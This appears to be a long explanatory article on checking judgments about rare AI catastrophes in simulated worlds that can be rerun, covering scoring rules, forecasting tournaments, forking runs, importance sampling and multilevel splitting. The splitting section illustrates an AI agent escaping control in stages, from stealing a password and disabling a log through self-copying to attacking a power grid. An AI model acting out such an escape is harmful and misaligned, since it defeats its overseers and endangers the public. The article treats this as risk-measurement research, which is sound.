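# Testing judgment about rare AI catastrophes in simulated worlds that can be rerun

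## Why judgment about AI catastrophes is hard to check

An AI catastrophe is an event in which artificial intelligence causes deaths on a global scale, up to and including human extinction. Governments, AI companies and researchers already make decisions based on beliefs about how likely this is, and those beliefs often differ by a factor of ten or more. Forecasters usually settle such differences by waiting for the outcome, but waiting helps very little here because the event has never happened, many of the forecasts run to 2100, and history cannot be rerun.

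One response is to test judgment in a simulated world, meaning a computer model or game with actors, rules and a history, whose builders can generate its future on demand. Each complete history is a run. If a disaster strikes in 30 of 10,000 runs from the same starting state, its in-simulator probability is 0.3%, and researchers can score any forecast against that figure. They can also test an oversight policy, a rule for how people review, limit or stop AI systems, by counting the disasters with and without it.

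### How forecasters earn a score

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) ties the value of a forecast for decisions to exactly this property. Calibration is not enough, though. Someone who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated and tells nobody whether to take an umbrella. Researchers therefore use proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score for stating their real beliefs. Two are standard:

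Brier score = (p − o)²

Log score = ln(q)

Here p is the probability given to the event, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and q is the probability given to whatever did happen. A forecaster who says 70% gets a Brier score of 0.09 and a log score of −0.36 if the event happens, and 0.49 and −1.20 if it does not. A perfect score is zero on both scales. The worst possible Brier score is 1 (or 2, since some authors double it), while the log score has no lower limit.

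The Brier score rewards honesty. If the true probability is r, the expected score for saying p is (p − r)² + r(1 − r). The second term is due to chance, so no forecaster can reduce it, and the first is zero only when p equals r. The log score also rewards honesty but punishes false certainty much more heavily. A forecaster who calls an event impossible scores minus infinity if it happens. For that reason, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a plan for forecasting tournaments on threats to human survival, prefer the log score for very unlikely events.

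These rules have a good record on ordinary political questions. In tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and collaborators identified "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on questions that resolved soon. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that their programme's average Brier scores on more than 400 questions were 25% to 70% lower than those of a control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts. But the organisers had picked questions about events that experts considered between 10% and 90% likely. The paper was a reply to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb, who had dismissed such tournaments as useless for extreme events. It concedes that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the gains from the programme's methods to shrink toward zero as events get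 rarer. It also says that nobody knew how rare events must be before the gains start to shrink, because nobody had tested it.

### Two forecasters and a one per cent event

A small example shows the statistical problem. Suppose two forecasters answer a long list of independent questions, each about an event whose true probability is 1%. Forecaster A always answers 1%, and forecaster B always answers 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of ten.

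On a typical question B nevertheless comes out ahead. Ninety-nine times in a hundred nothing happens, and B, who was surer of that, beats A by about 0.009 on the log score. On the hundredth question the event happens and A gains 2.303. A's expected advantage per question is therefore

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999) ≈ 0.014

The differences in log score between A and B add up to the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the outcomes are under A's forecasts than under B's. A ratio of 20 to 1 is a fair standard of evidence, and ln(20) is about 3.0. At a difference of 0.014 per question, reaching 3.0 takes roughly 210 resolved questions.

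That figure is an average, and the actual result can easily differ from it by chance. We would expect about two events among 210 such questions. There is a 12% chance that none will occur, in which case the record favours B, the worse forecaster, by nearly 7 to 1. The record favours the better forecaster by more than 20 to 1 only if at least three events occur, which has about a 35% chance.

The Brier score does worse. By the formula above, the expected gap between A and B is (0.001 − 0.01)², or 0.000081 per question, while a single event shifts the comparison by about 0.018, more than two hundred times as much. A and B would have to answer nearly 2,000 questions for the average gap to be two standard errors above zero. The number of questions needed rises in proportion as events become rarer. With a true probability of 0.01% and the same tenfold error, the 210 questions become about 21,000.

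No one has 210 independent questions about AI catastrophes, let alone resolved ones. The answers also arrive slowly. *Long range subjective probability* examines forecasts about nuclear proliferation and shifting national borders that experts made in 1988 and 1997, over periods of up to 25 years, so the last answers arrived in 2022. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues note that risk analysts most often define a risk as a relative frequency, such as the 1 in 8 million annual chance that floods kill a given person in the United States. But a unique event has no record of similar events from which to calculate a frequency. Waiting for disasters and grading forecasters only on those also fails, because it rewards whoever predicts disaster every time.

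### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

People argue when their judgment can't be scored, and in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock runs with the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, organised such an argument on a large scale. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Participants first forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams. Finally, they saw other teams' forecasts and could revise their own once more. Everyone had to explain their forecasts in writing, and the organisers paid cash prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful.

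The final forecasts for the year 2100, as Karger gave them in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, were these:

| Event by 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2% |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
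| Asteroids or other natural causes bring extinction | 0.004% | almost the same |

In the last row, where geology and astronomy supply something like a base rate, the two groups agreed on a very small number, so the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything. The groups' estimates for AI, which has no such base rate, differed by a factor of eight.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. On AI extinction, the experts started at 6% and the superforecasters at 0.5%. The gap narrowed from a factor of twelve to a factor of eight, which is still very large. Karger was reluctant to credit persuasion for the change, since the news was also changing during those months. The 2025 paper suggests that participants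 were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, while any result that could embarrass them was far off.

A smaller follow-up project brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group put the risk at about 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, by Karger's account, came to understand one another's arguments well. The organisers then looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring the two sides closer. The best question they found would close, in expectation, about one percentage point of the gap.

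Accuracy on short-run questions has not so far revealed whose forecasts about 2100 to trust. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them, and accuracy had almost no correlation with a participant's views on long-run risk. Both groups had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. This counts against the superforecasters on AI progress, but the participants who expected fast progress were not reliably the ones who expected catastrophe.

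It is also unclear whether people mean such small probabilities literally. The organisers also surveyed the public, who put AI extinction by 2100 at 2%, between the superforecasters' and experts' medians. When the researchers showed members of the same public group a list of reference odds for rare events, the median answer fell to 1 in 30 million. Some of that drop is anchoring, since several people just picked the lowest number on the list. When Karger described the result, no one had yet tested whether superforecasters and experts would shift in the same way, and Karger warned against assuming that the truth lies between their two medians.

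### The proposal to practise in simulated worlds

Some rare events have known frequencies, and a judge can practise on those. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a given American dies of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million, then moved to 1 in 70,000 after hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000. The answer is around 1 in 50,000. A single improved guess could be luck, but the exercise shows that a researcher can test judgment about small probabilities when the answer is known.

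Bee stings, however, have none of the dynamics that make AI risk hard to judge, such as feedback between rivals or growth that suddenly accelerates. The 2022 plan by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock is meant to add them. Before attempting any question about human survival, forecasters would do exercises in simulated worlds, with practice at probabilities below 1%. They would learn to tell stable systems, in which negative feedback damps a shock, from unstable ones, in which positive feedback amplifies it. One exercise might use a climate model that stays close to its long-term trend, and another a climate model with exponential change. Parallel exercises on pandemics and nuclear deterrence would follow, so that the skill might carry over between subjects.

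The exercises would also catch logical errors, which can be detected without knowing what happens. For example, a forecaster has made a mistake if they assign a lower probability to war within three years than to war within one year.

The plan's weak point is that skill learned in a simulated world may not transfer to judgment about AI. According to a footnote in the plan, a century of research has shown how hard it is to get large, repeatable transfer of training, even between subjects that differ only on the surface. This is a problem for testing as well as teaching, because if skill at one simulated world doesn't transfer, a high score there is weak evidence of good judgment about AI. The plan reports no trial of the exercises. It mentions FOCUS, a US intelligence programme on counterfactual forecasting, as a related but less ambitious effort. ForecastBench-Sim has since applied a similar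 idea to AI forecasters in a strategy game.

For questions that nobody can resolve in time, the plan relies mainly on reciprocal scoring. Two separate teams of accurate forecasters each predict the other team's median forecast, and they are scored as soon as both have answered. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) found that people scored this way were as accurate on resolvable questions as people scored on real outcomes. However, two teams can still agree because they share a misconception, and no later event corrects them.

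### Three uses of a simulated world

A simulated world produces an outcome to check judgments against, whereas reciprocal scoring can only compare them with other people's opinions. The use of that outcome depends on the question being asked, and discussions of the subject often confuse three questions that need different evidence.

**Testing a judge** means finding out whether a person or an AI system puts sound probabilities on rare events. The simulated world must demand the same skill as judging real AI catastrophes, but it doesn't have to depict AI development accurately. The test needs many forecasts of events whose probabilities in the simulator are known, made by judges who haven't seen the answers. It also needs some evidence that judges who do well in the simulator do well on real questions, because otherwise it shows only that they can forecast the simulator.

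**Testing a policy** means finding out whether a rule makes disaster less likely. Real history offers no second run without the rule, which is why claims about what a policy would have prevented never get a definite answer. A simulated world can provide both histories. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose to measure a policy M by its absolute reduction of risk:

P(disaster without M) − P(disaster with M)

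A comparison of policies in a simulated world applies to the real one only if the simulation correctly models how the policies work, for instance how AI developers respond to an inspection. The simulation can be somewhat wrong about the overall rate of disaster and still rank two policies correctly. But with the wrong rate, it can't show whether either policy is worth its cost, because halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 prevents a hundred times as many disasters as halving a risk of 1 in 100,000.

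Good judgment does not guarantee good policy, either. In an illustration by Tetlock and colleagues, a forecaster of roughly superforecaster skill who catches half of all real threats raises a false alarm in 16% of harmless cases, while an ordinary forecaster who catches the same share does so in 31%. Better judgment therefore means fewer false alarms for the same share of threats caught, but someone still has to decide how many false alarms to accept to catch one more threat, which a test of forecasting skill does not settle.

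**Estimating the real probability of catastrophe** is the most demanding use of a simulated world, because the simulated disaster rate has to match the real one. A million runs will give a precise probability of disaster within the simulator, but they won't correct structural errors, which are mistakes in what the model leaves out or in how its parts interact. Evidence that the model is accurate has to come from the real world, through measurements of the things it assumes and successful predictions of events its builders did not use to construct it. A forecaster with an excellent record in simulated worlds may deserve more attention on AI extinction, but the share of simulated histories that end in disaster is not evidence for that forecaster's estimate unless the model has been separately validated.

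## Building a world that can be rerun and counting how often disaster strikes

The builder of a simulated world decides who acts in it, what the computer saves, whether disaster is scripted, how a program recognises a disaster and how much the forecasters see. These decisions determine what the count of disasters measures and the resources needed to obtain it.

### Rules, games and language models

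The simplest choice is a rule-based agent-based model, in which many actors follow written rules and their interactions produce large-scale outcomes. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, households of two colours live on a grid, and a household moves to a random empty square if too few of its neighbours share its colour. Segregated districts appear even when households only mildly prefer neighbours of their own colour. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulating societies with language models, uses Schelling's model as a reference case because researchers already understand its dynamics and can reproduce them.

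Written rules also let a builder state exactly what causes what. DARPA, the US military research agency, relied on this in its Ground Truth programme, which tested social science methods on artificial societies. *The Ground Truth program* (Naugle, Russell and colleagues, 2022) describes its four worlds: daily life in a city of 10,000 agents, financial governance, disaster response and geopolitical conflict. Each team of builders drew a graph of its world, with an arrow between two variables wherever the code used one to compute the other. Evaluators checked the graph against the code for missing causes and for arrows the code did not support. With a reliable graph, they could grade participants' explanations as well as their predictions.

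A strategy game already simulates an economy, diplomacy and war, and it can be saved and reloaded. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a turn-based game modelled on the Civilization series. But Freeciv's designers wrote its rules to make a good game, so its rates of war and collapse may not match those in the real world.

In a society of language-model agents, an agent can misread a warning, argue about it and lead its friends to the wrong exit. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) simulates the evacuation of 12,278 people from an outdoor graduation ceremony. A language model decides where each person wants to go and why, while a deterministic program moves the crowd and spreads the hazard. Even with a small, cheap model, the designers had to limit its use, so they gave each agent a short context instead of a long memory and call the model only when something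 in that context changes. *SocioVerse2* includes a simulated social network that limits model use differently, with language models driving the core users and simple rules driving the rest.

### Seeds, forks and replay

A simulation uses a pseudorandom number generator to decide chance events. The generator is a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long stream of numbers that look random. If a builder starts a rule-based world twice from the same state with the same seed, the two histories are identical. A new seed gives a different history of the same world. To restart a run from the middle, the builder must have saved every variable in the world and the generator's position in its stream.

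A fork is a run that starts from a saved state with something changed. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) defines it more strictly, as a run that changes one declared factor, such as the version of an agent, a hidden disturbance or a policy setting. Even then, comparing one pair of runs proves little, because they can diverge by chance as well as because of the change. The builder therefore needs to run each branch many times from the saved state.

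*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses this idea to find out which step of an AI agent's work led to a failure. The tool goes back to a chosen step, lets the agent decide again, runs the rest forward many times and compares how often the runs fail. Rerunning from an early, unimportant step also reruns the decisive step later on, so the early step appears to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new decision still prevents the failure.

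When AI agents work on a computer, each saved state must include both the computer's files and the agent's context, captured at the same moment. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training software agents, stores the two together after every turn. It doesn't allow background processes, so everything that persists between turns is on disk. Each run forked from a saved state writes its changes to a separate layer, so many runs can share the same history with little overhead.

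Replaying a recorded run means reconstructing what happened without querying the AI models again. According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), this works if the code and settings stay fixed, the program's own steps are deterministic, and the recording holds every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the state. The replay program must also check that each recorded answer matches the request it originally answered. A replay helps in investigating one disaster, but it can't show how often disasters happen because it produces the same history every time. If a fork departs from the recorded run and an agent makes a tool request that has no recorded answer, the builder needs an explicit rule for what the simulated tool returns, as *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out.

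### Scripted and emergent disasters

Users of WhatIf put a hazard on the map, such as a fire, a chemical release or a gunman, and watch how the crowd reacts. This helps answer questions about the response, such as whether a clearer announcement saves lives. It can't show how often fires start, because the user decides whether one occurs.

Other builders let disasters emerge from how the agents interact. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studies three societies of language-model agents whose own choices lead to extreme events such as soaring inflation, market turmoil and polarised opinion. To find the causes, the researchers rerun a history, keeping some actions and replacing the rest with actions that experts had marked as safe. They found that a small group of agents typically drove the event. When disasters emerge this way, their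 frequency is a result of the simulation rather than an input, but it still depends entirely on the rules and models the builder chose.

To count disasters, a program needs a measurable definition, such as "the population falls by 10% within five years" rather than "civilisation collapses". Tang and colleagues give each society a numerical measure of risk and date the disaster to the moment the measure first passes a threshold set by experts. The choice of threshold can greatly change the frequency, so a careful builder reports the count at several thresholds.

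Another language model could judge whether a disaster happened when the outcome is a conversation or a document, but Shah prefers fixed rules because a judge's errors add noise. When disasters are rare, the errors also add bias. Suppose disaster strikes in 1% of runs, and the judge catches all of these but also wrongly reports a disaster in 1% of the other runs. The measured rate would be about 2%, and more runs would not correct it.

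### What forecasters see

In ForecastBench-Sim, forecasters read a report on the game at turn 60, with tables, past figures and maps, but they cannot see the saved game. Lee and colleagues also ask questions about the report's contents to distinguish forecasters who misread it from those who judged badly.

The builders and participants in the Ground Truth programme never communicated directly. An evaluation team passed data and questions between them so that nothing about the causal rules leaked. Participants received a small package of data and could then request surveys or experiments, with realistic limits on how much of the population they could sample. Naugle and colleagues report that these limits caused major frustration. The organisers relaxed them in the second round and handed over all the observable data for the prediction tests in the third. This shifted the test from gathering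 evidence towards reasoning from it.

Hiding information can also change the right answer. The simulator's probability is for one exact saved state, including everything the report leaves out. A report might fit two saved games equally well, one with a loyal army and one with generals planning a coup. If the chance of civil war is 1% in the first game and 21% in the second, the best forecast from the report is 11%, which is ten percentage points off in both. A fair grader would average the probability over many saved states that fit the same report.

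### Why worlds built on commercial language models do not repeat

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and then usually draws one at random. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) trace how one different draw can lead to a different tool call, tool reply and state of the world. Setting a random seed makes the draw repeatable only if the probabilities are the same each time, and on a commercial service they may not be. The provider processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch slightly changes the rounding in the arithmetic. Customers cannot see or control the batch size.

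Some services let users set the "temperature", the randomness of the draw, to zero, which reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeats of the same prompt at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and 9% for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Anthropic has removed the temperature setting altogether from the October 2026 version of its programming interface, according to its *Model deprecations*.

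Providers also withdraw models. Tang and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku, among other models, in a preprint dated 17 February 2026. Two days later Anthropic announced that it would retire the model, and requests to it on Anthropic's own platforms have failed since 20 April. The company lists the loss to comparative research among the downsides of retiring models. It has promised to preserve the models and hopes to make them available again at some point.

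Exact repetition matters for debugging a run or checking someone else's result. Counting disasters only requires that every run come from the same distribution. Randomly sampled tokens are fine, since they are another source of chance, but if the model changes, the runs before and after the change come from different distributions. A builder who runs an open model on their own machines can keep the model fixed and make runs repeat exactly. Shah observed that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed replays exactly. For models that serve many requests at once, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that gives repeatable output with an average slowdown of 34%.

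The larger obstacle is the amount of computation each run takes. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) rebuilt a small game in which 24 agents settle on a shared name. A single run took about 200 calls to a language model, so ten thousand runs would take about two million.

Researchers who need many runs replace the language model with a rule-based stand-in that takes less compute. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) did this in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* to get 100 runs of each of three situations in which agents exchange information and one of them may turn saboteur. Their stand-in was a simple function that imitates the model's answers, and they first checked that the two versions of the simulation behaved similarly. That check is good evidence about typical behaviour but much weaker evidence about rare behaviour, because a rule fitted to a few hundred runs contains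 nothing about what the model does once in a million. Researchers have to measure that rare behaviour separately and add it to the stand-in.

### A toy company

A deliberately crude company will serve as the worked example from here on. Its AI agents take 1,000 consequential actions a year, and each action is harmful with probability 1 in 10,000, independently of the others. A reviewer checks every action but misses 10% of the harmful ones. A run lasts one year, and catastrophe means at least one harmful action that the reviewer misses. Its probability is

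1 − (1 − 0.0001 × 0.1)^1000 ≈ 0.00995

or about 1%. The toy company is a rule-based stand-in of the barest kind, with one number for the AI agents and another for the reviewer. Nobody needs a simulation to find its disaster rate, and that makes it useful, because we can check any method of counting against the known answer.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a researcher doesn't know the formula and simply runs the company n times. The share of runs that end in catastrophe varies from one batch of runs to the next, and its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is

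√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true probability. For 10,000 runs this gives √(0.00995 × 0.99005 / 10,000), or about 0.1 percentage points. The researcher expects about 100 catastrophes and will usually count between 80 and 120, for an estimate between 0.8% and 1.2%. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

For a rare event, the relative error is more informative, and it is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of disasters counted. Counting a hundred disasters gives a relative error of about 10%. If the company's risk were one in a million, observing that many would take about 100 million runs.

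Often none of the runs ends in disaster. If each run has probability p of disaster, the chance that n runs all end safely is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, since ln(0.05) is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, a researcher can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 1%. The toy company, whose risk is almost exactly 1%, would get through 300 years without a catastrophe in about one attempt in twenty.

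Earlier studies of societies of language-model agents often relied on a single run. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) uses 30 runs of a simulated technology forum, identical except for the seed. Thirty runs are enough to measure ordinary activity on the forum, but if none had contained a particular disaster, the rule implies that its probability could still have been nearly 10%.

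Researchers can compare two policies with fewer runs by using the same random seeds for both, a method called common random numbers. Suppose a better reviewer misses 5% of harmful actions, so that the risk is 0.5%. With 10,000 separate runs for each reviewer, the standard error of the difference is about 0.12 percentage points. If both reviewers instead face the same simulated years, and the better one catches everything the other catches, the standard error falls to 0.07 points. Matching that with separate runs would take three times as many. Shah notes that the method is hard to apply to language-model agents, because their contexts diverge after a fork and the same random number no longer has the same effect.

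### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the researcher changes the probabilities in the simulation so that disaster strikes more often, then corrects for the change by weighting each run. A run's weight is its probability in the original world divided by its probability in the altered one. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the disastrous runs, divided by the total number of runs. On average, it equals the probability of disaster in the original world, provided that every route to disaster there is still possible in the altered one.

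For the toy company, let the chance that an action is harmful rise tenfold, to 1 in 1,000. Catastrophe now strikes in 9.5% of runs instead of 1%. A run with exactly one harmful action gets the weight

(0.0001 / 0.001) × (0.9999 / 0.999)^999 ≈ 0.25

and a run with two gets about 0.025. The estimate still averages 0.995%, but it varies less, and 10,000 altered runs are as accurate as about 46,000 ordinary ones.

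Raising the chance a hundredfold, however, would require about 190 times as many runs as plain simulation. A typical altered year then has ten harmful actions, which practically never happens in the original company, so its weight is almost zero. Catastrophes there nearly always involve a single harmful action. Such years are rare in the altered world and each gets a weight of more than 200, so the estimate depends on whether a few of them turn up.

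*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to the outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage. An altered model can fail far more often than the original and still give a useless estimate if it rarely produces the failures that matter most in the original. We can see the mistake from the formula in the toy company, but in a complicated world a researcher may see only frequent disasters and a stable estimate, with no sign that the estimate is too low.

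### Multilevel splitting

Splitting spends more computing time on runs that have already moved towards disaster, without changing the simulation's probabilities. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) traces both splitting and importance sampling to the 1950s. Engineers use a version of splitting called subset simulation to estimate the failure rates of highly reliable systems, as *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) describes.

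The researcher first chooses a measure of progress towards disaster and divides it into levels. For an AI agent that escapes its developers' control, the levels might be stealing a password, disabling a log, copying itself to an outside server, acquiring money, hiring help and attacking a power grid. The researcher then starts 1,000 runs, stops each one when it reaches the first level or can no longer do so, and notes what share got there. The saved states of the successful runs become the starting points for 1,000 new forks with fresh seeds, which continue until they reach the second level or fail. This repeats up to the last level. The estimated probability of disaster is the product of the shares:

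P(disaster) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × … × P(level 6 given level 5)

Suppose each step has a probability of 0.1, so that disaster is a one-in-a-million event. At each stage about 100 of the 1,000 partial runs succeed, and the squared relative error of that stage's share is (1 − 0.1) / (1,000 × 0.1), or 0.009. If the stages are independent, the squared errors roughly add up:

relative error ≈ √(6 × 0.009) ≈ 23%

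Plain simulation would need more than 18 million complete runs to match this, and splitting has used 6,000 partial ones.

The example assumes that the stages are equally likely and that the runs are independent. Equally likely stages are the most efficient arrangement for a given number of stages. If one stage had a probability of 0.001 and the other five were equally likely, with the overall probability unchanged, the relative error would be about 100%, and there would be a 37% chance that no run got through the hard stage. Adaptive versions of the method avoid this by choosing the levels as they go. They repeatedly discard the runs that have made the least progress and replace them with new ones that have got further. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, prove that the resulting estimate is right on average,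 however many runs the researcher discards at each step. Their proof also assumes that the replacements are independent draws. Real forks share a past, and if the 100 survivors of one stage are near-copies of each other, they carry less information than 100 separate runs.

### When splitting fails

Splitting can underestimate the risk if its measure of progress misses a route to disaster. Suppose half of the one-in-a-million risk comes from agents that steal passwords and copy themselves, and the other half from a route that is harder to notice, such as a slowly corrupted database that looks normal until everything fails. The levels track only the first route. Nearly every time a researcher carries out the procedure, the estimate will be close to one in two million, half the true risk, with a small apparent error. About once in 2,000 attempts, one of the first 1,000 runs will happen to end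 in disaster by the second route, and the estimate will jump to about 1 in 1,000. The average over all attempts is correct, but nobody carries out 2,000 attempts, and a researcher who saw the jump would probably suspect a bug.

*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) reports a similar effect in a simple physical model, where a particle can reach its target through either of two channels. The choice of progress measure changed how many simulated paths went through each channel and how much the estimates fluctuated. In one case, all 20 paths remaining at the end descended from only two of the original paths.

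The ideal measure of progress is the probability of disaster from the current state, but that is what the researcher is trying to find out, so in practice they have to guess. *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014) used this probability in models where it was available, which kept the variance close to the ideal value.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, show how much depends on the guess. They estimated that a small story-writing model had about a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of turning a given harmless opening into a toxic story. Their method, a relative of splitting, extends many partial stories by a few words, sorts them into groups, then copies stories in thinly populated groups and removes stories from crowded ones. Each story carries a weight, and the copying and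 removal leave each group's total weight unchanged, so the final estimate is right on average however the stories are grouped.

Whether the method beat plain sampling depended on how the unfinished stories were grouped. The best version in that test grouped them by the model's internal activity at first and later by a toxicity score, and was 2.16 times as efficient as plain sampling. Using the toxicity score from the beginning was only 0.38 times as efficient, because a story's opening words rarely show whether it will become toxic. Random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient, and 91% of attempts with it found no toxic story. Even the best result is far below the 3,000-fold saving in the idealised example. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that an adaptive form of splitting similarly reduced the number of estimates of exactly zero and often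 improved accuracy.

Some disasters happen without passing through intermediate levels first. Tang and colleagues measured how long before each extreme event most of the risk had formed. In their simulated economy, it had often formed in the first half of the run, so a researcher who measures the right thing has time to notice progress toward the event. In the stock market and the social network, most of it formed just before the event. The toy company is an extreme case, since a year can be normal until a single action causes the disaster. Importance sampling or plain counting is the better choice there.

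### Luck in the simulator and doubt about its settings

All of these methods reduce error due to luck. They do nothing about uncertainty over the numbers that went into the simulator. Suppose the toy company's managers don't know how often their agents take harmful actions and consider three rates equally plausible:

| Chance that an action is harmful | Chance of catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
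| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% |

A million runs at the middle rate would put the risk at 1.0% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, but that error doesn't include uncertainty about the rate itself. The managers' overall probability of catastrophe is the average of the three rows, about 3.5%, and most of it comes from the row with the highest risk. To reflect both kinds of uncertainty, a researcher draws the settings at random, carries out many runs with each draw, and reports the spread between draws separately from the random variation within each draw. Only better measurement of the agents can narrow the spread between draws.

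In a world of language-model agents, the wording of the instructions is also a setting. Downes and colleagues based their naming game on a published study and varied six details that someone rebuilding it might get wrong. In their baseline version, the group settled on the name that individual agents favoured in 35% of 20 runs. Changing the memory format, the scoring and the pairing of agents moved that share to between 30% and 55%, a spread that chance could explain with only 20 runs. But the share was 100% when the instructions addressed the model as a player instead of an outside observer. The original paper did specify the observer's role, but in a phrase that is easy to overlook. Downes and colleagues also reviewed 28 published simulations and found that none fully specified its main call to the language model, so two careful teams could build different worlds from the same description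 and count different frequencies. Varying the settings also won't reveal a structural error, because a cause that the builder left out has no setting to vary.

### Scoring forecasts against a frequency

A simulated world that is run only once gives forecasters the same noisy feedback as real history. If the organisers run the toy company for a single year and score forecasts against the outcome, forecaster B from the earlier example, who always answers 0.1%, will nearly always beat forecaster A, who always answers 1%.

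If the organisers run the year 10,000 times from the same starting state, they can compare each forecast with the share of runs that ended in catastrophe. B's forecast would come out closer only if they counted 55 catastrophes or fewer when they should expect about 100, which practically never happens. With 300 runs, B's forecast would still come out closer about one time in five. Rarer events therefore require more runs, and for very rare events the organisers need splitting or importance sampling to estimate the probability against which they score the forecasts.

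Lee and colleagues propose this kind of scoring as an extension of ForecastBench-Sim, which so far scores each forecast against one continuation of the game. It would remove the luck of the outcome from the score, but 10,000 reruns of one world would still test a forecaster on only one question. Forecaster A, who says 1% to everything, would get an almost perfect score on the toy company without knowing anything about it. To detect this, the organisers have to ask about many different worlds, with risks from one in ten to one in a million, and see whether A's answers change.

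## Testing people in simulated societies and games

Two US government programmes have used simulated worlds to test human judgment on a large scale. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran FOCUS from 2018 to 2021, which asked people what would have happened in a game if one thing had been different. DARPA's Ground Truth programme had research teams study four artificial societies without knowing the rules. The programmes show how people cope with an unfamiliar simulated world, and how easily an organiser can spend years on one and still have too few results to interpret, but neither tested judgment about rare disasters.

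### Counterfactual questions in FOCUS

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened if one thing had been different, and reviews of past failures depend on the answers. A review might conclude that analysts would have foreseen a coup if they had considered more hypotheses, and that conclusion becomes a lesson and eventually official practice. IARPA's *Proposers Day Notification for Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* (2017) noted that little research existed on how often such conclusions are right.

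IARPA wanted analysts to be able to say how history would have differed if actor X had done action Y on date Z. Real history can't be rerun to check their answers, so the agency had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. In a game, organisers can play to the end to get the factual history, then replay from an earlier save with something changed to see what would have happened instead. Lee and colleagues later built what-if questions in Freeciv this way, by editing a copy of a saved game.

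Stratego, one of the FOCUS games, shows how such a question differs from an ordinary forecast. In this board game, each player hides the ranks of their pieces from the other. Suppose Red attacked on the left and lost, and the question is whether Red would have won by attacking on the right. A participant who has studied the whole factual game may know, from a capture late in play, that Blue's strongest piece was on the right all along. Someone forecasting at the moment of the attack would not know that. The factual game is therefore useful evidence about the alternative one, but it can also mislead, because people who know that Red lost can easily assume the loss was inevitable.

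### Twelve hours on eighteen questions

IARPA was looking for methods that lead people through their reasoning step by step, and several groups competed to supply them. Tetlock and Mellers entered a successor to their superforecasting project, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. The best-documented entry is IMPACT, a process that Widmer, Summerville and colleagues describe in their research poster *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*.

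Participants spent an hour learning one of five simulations. These included Stratego and Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They then had three hours of training and practice in IMPACT. In teams of three, they did 12 hours of analysis over six days and answered 18 questions, six on each of three counterfactual scenarios.

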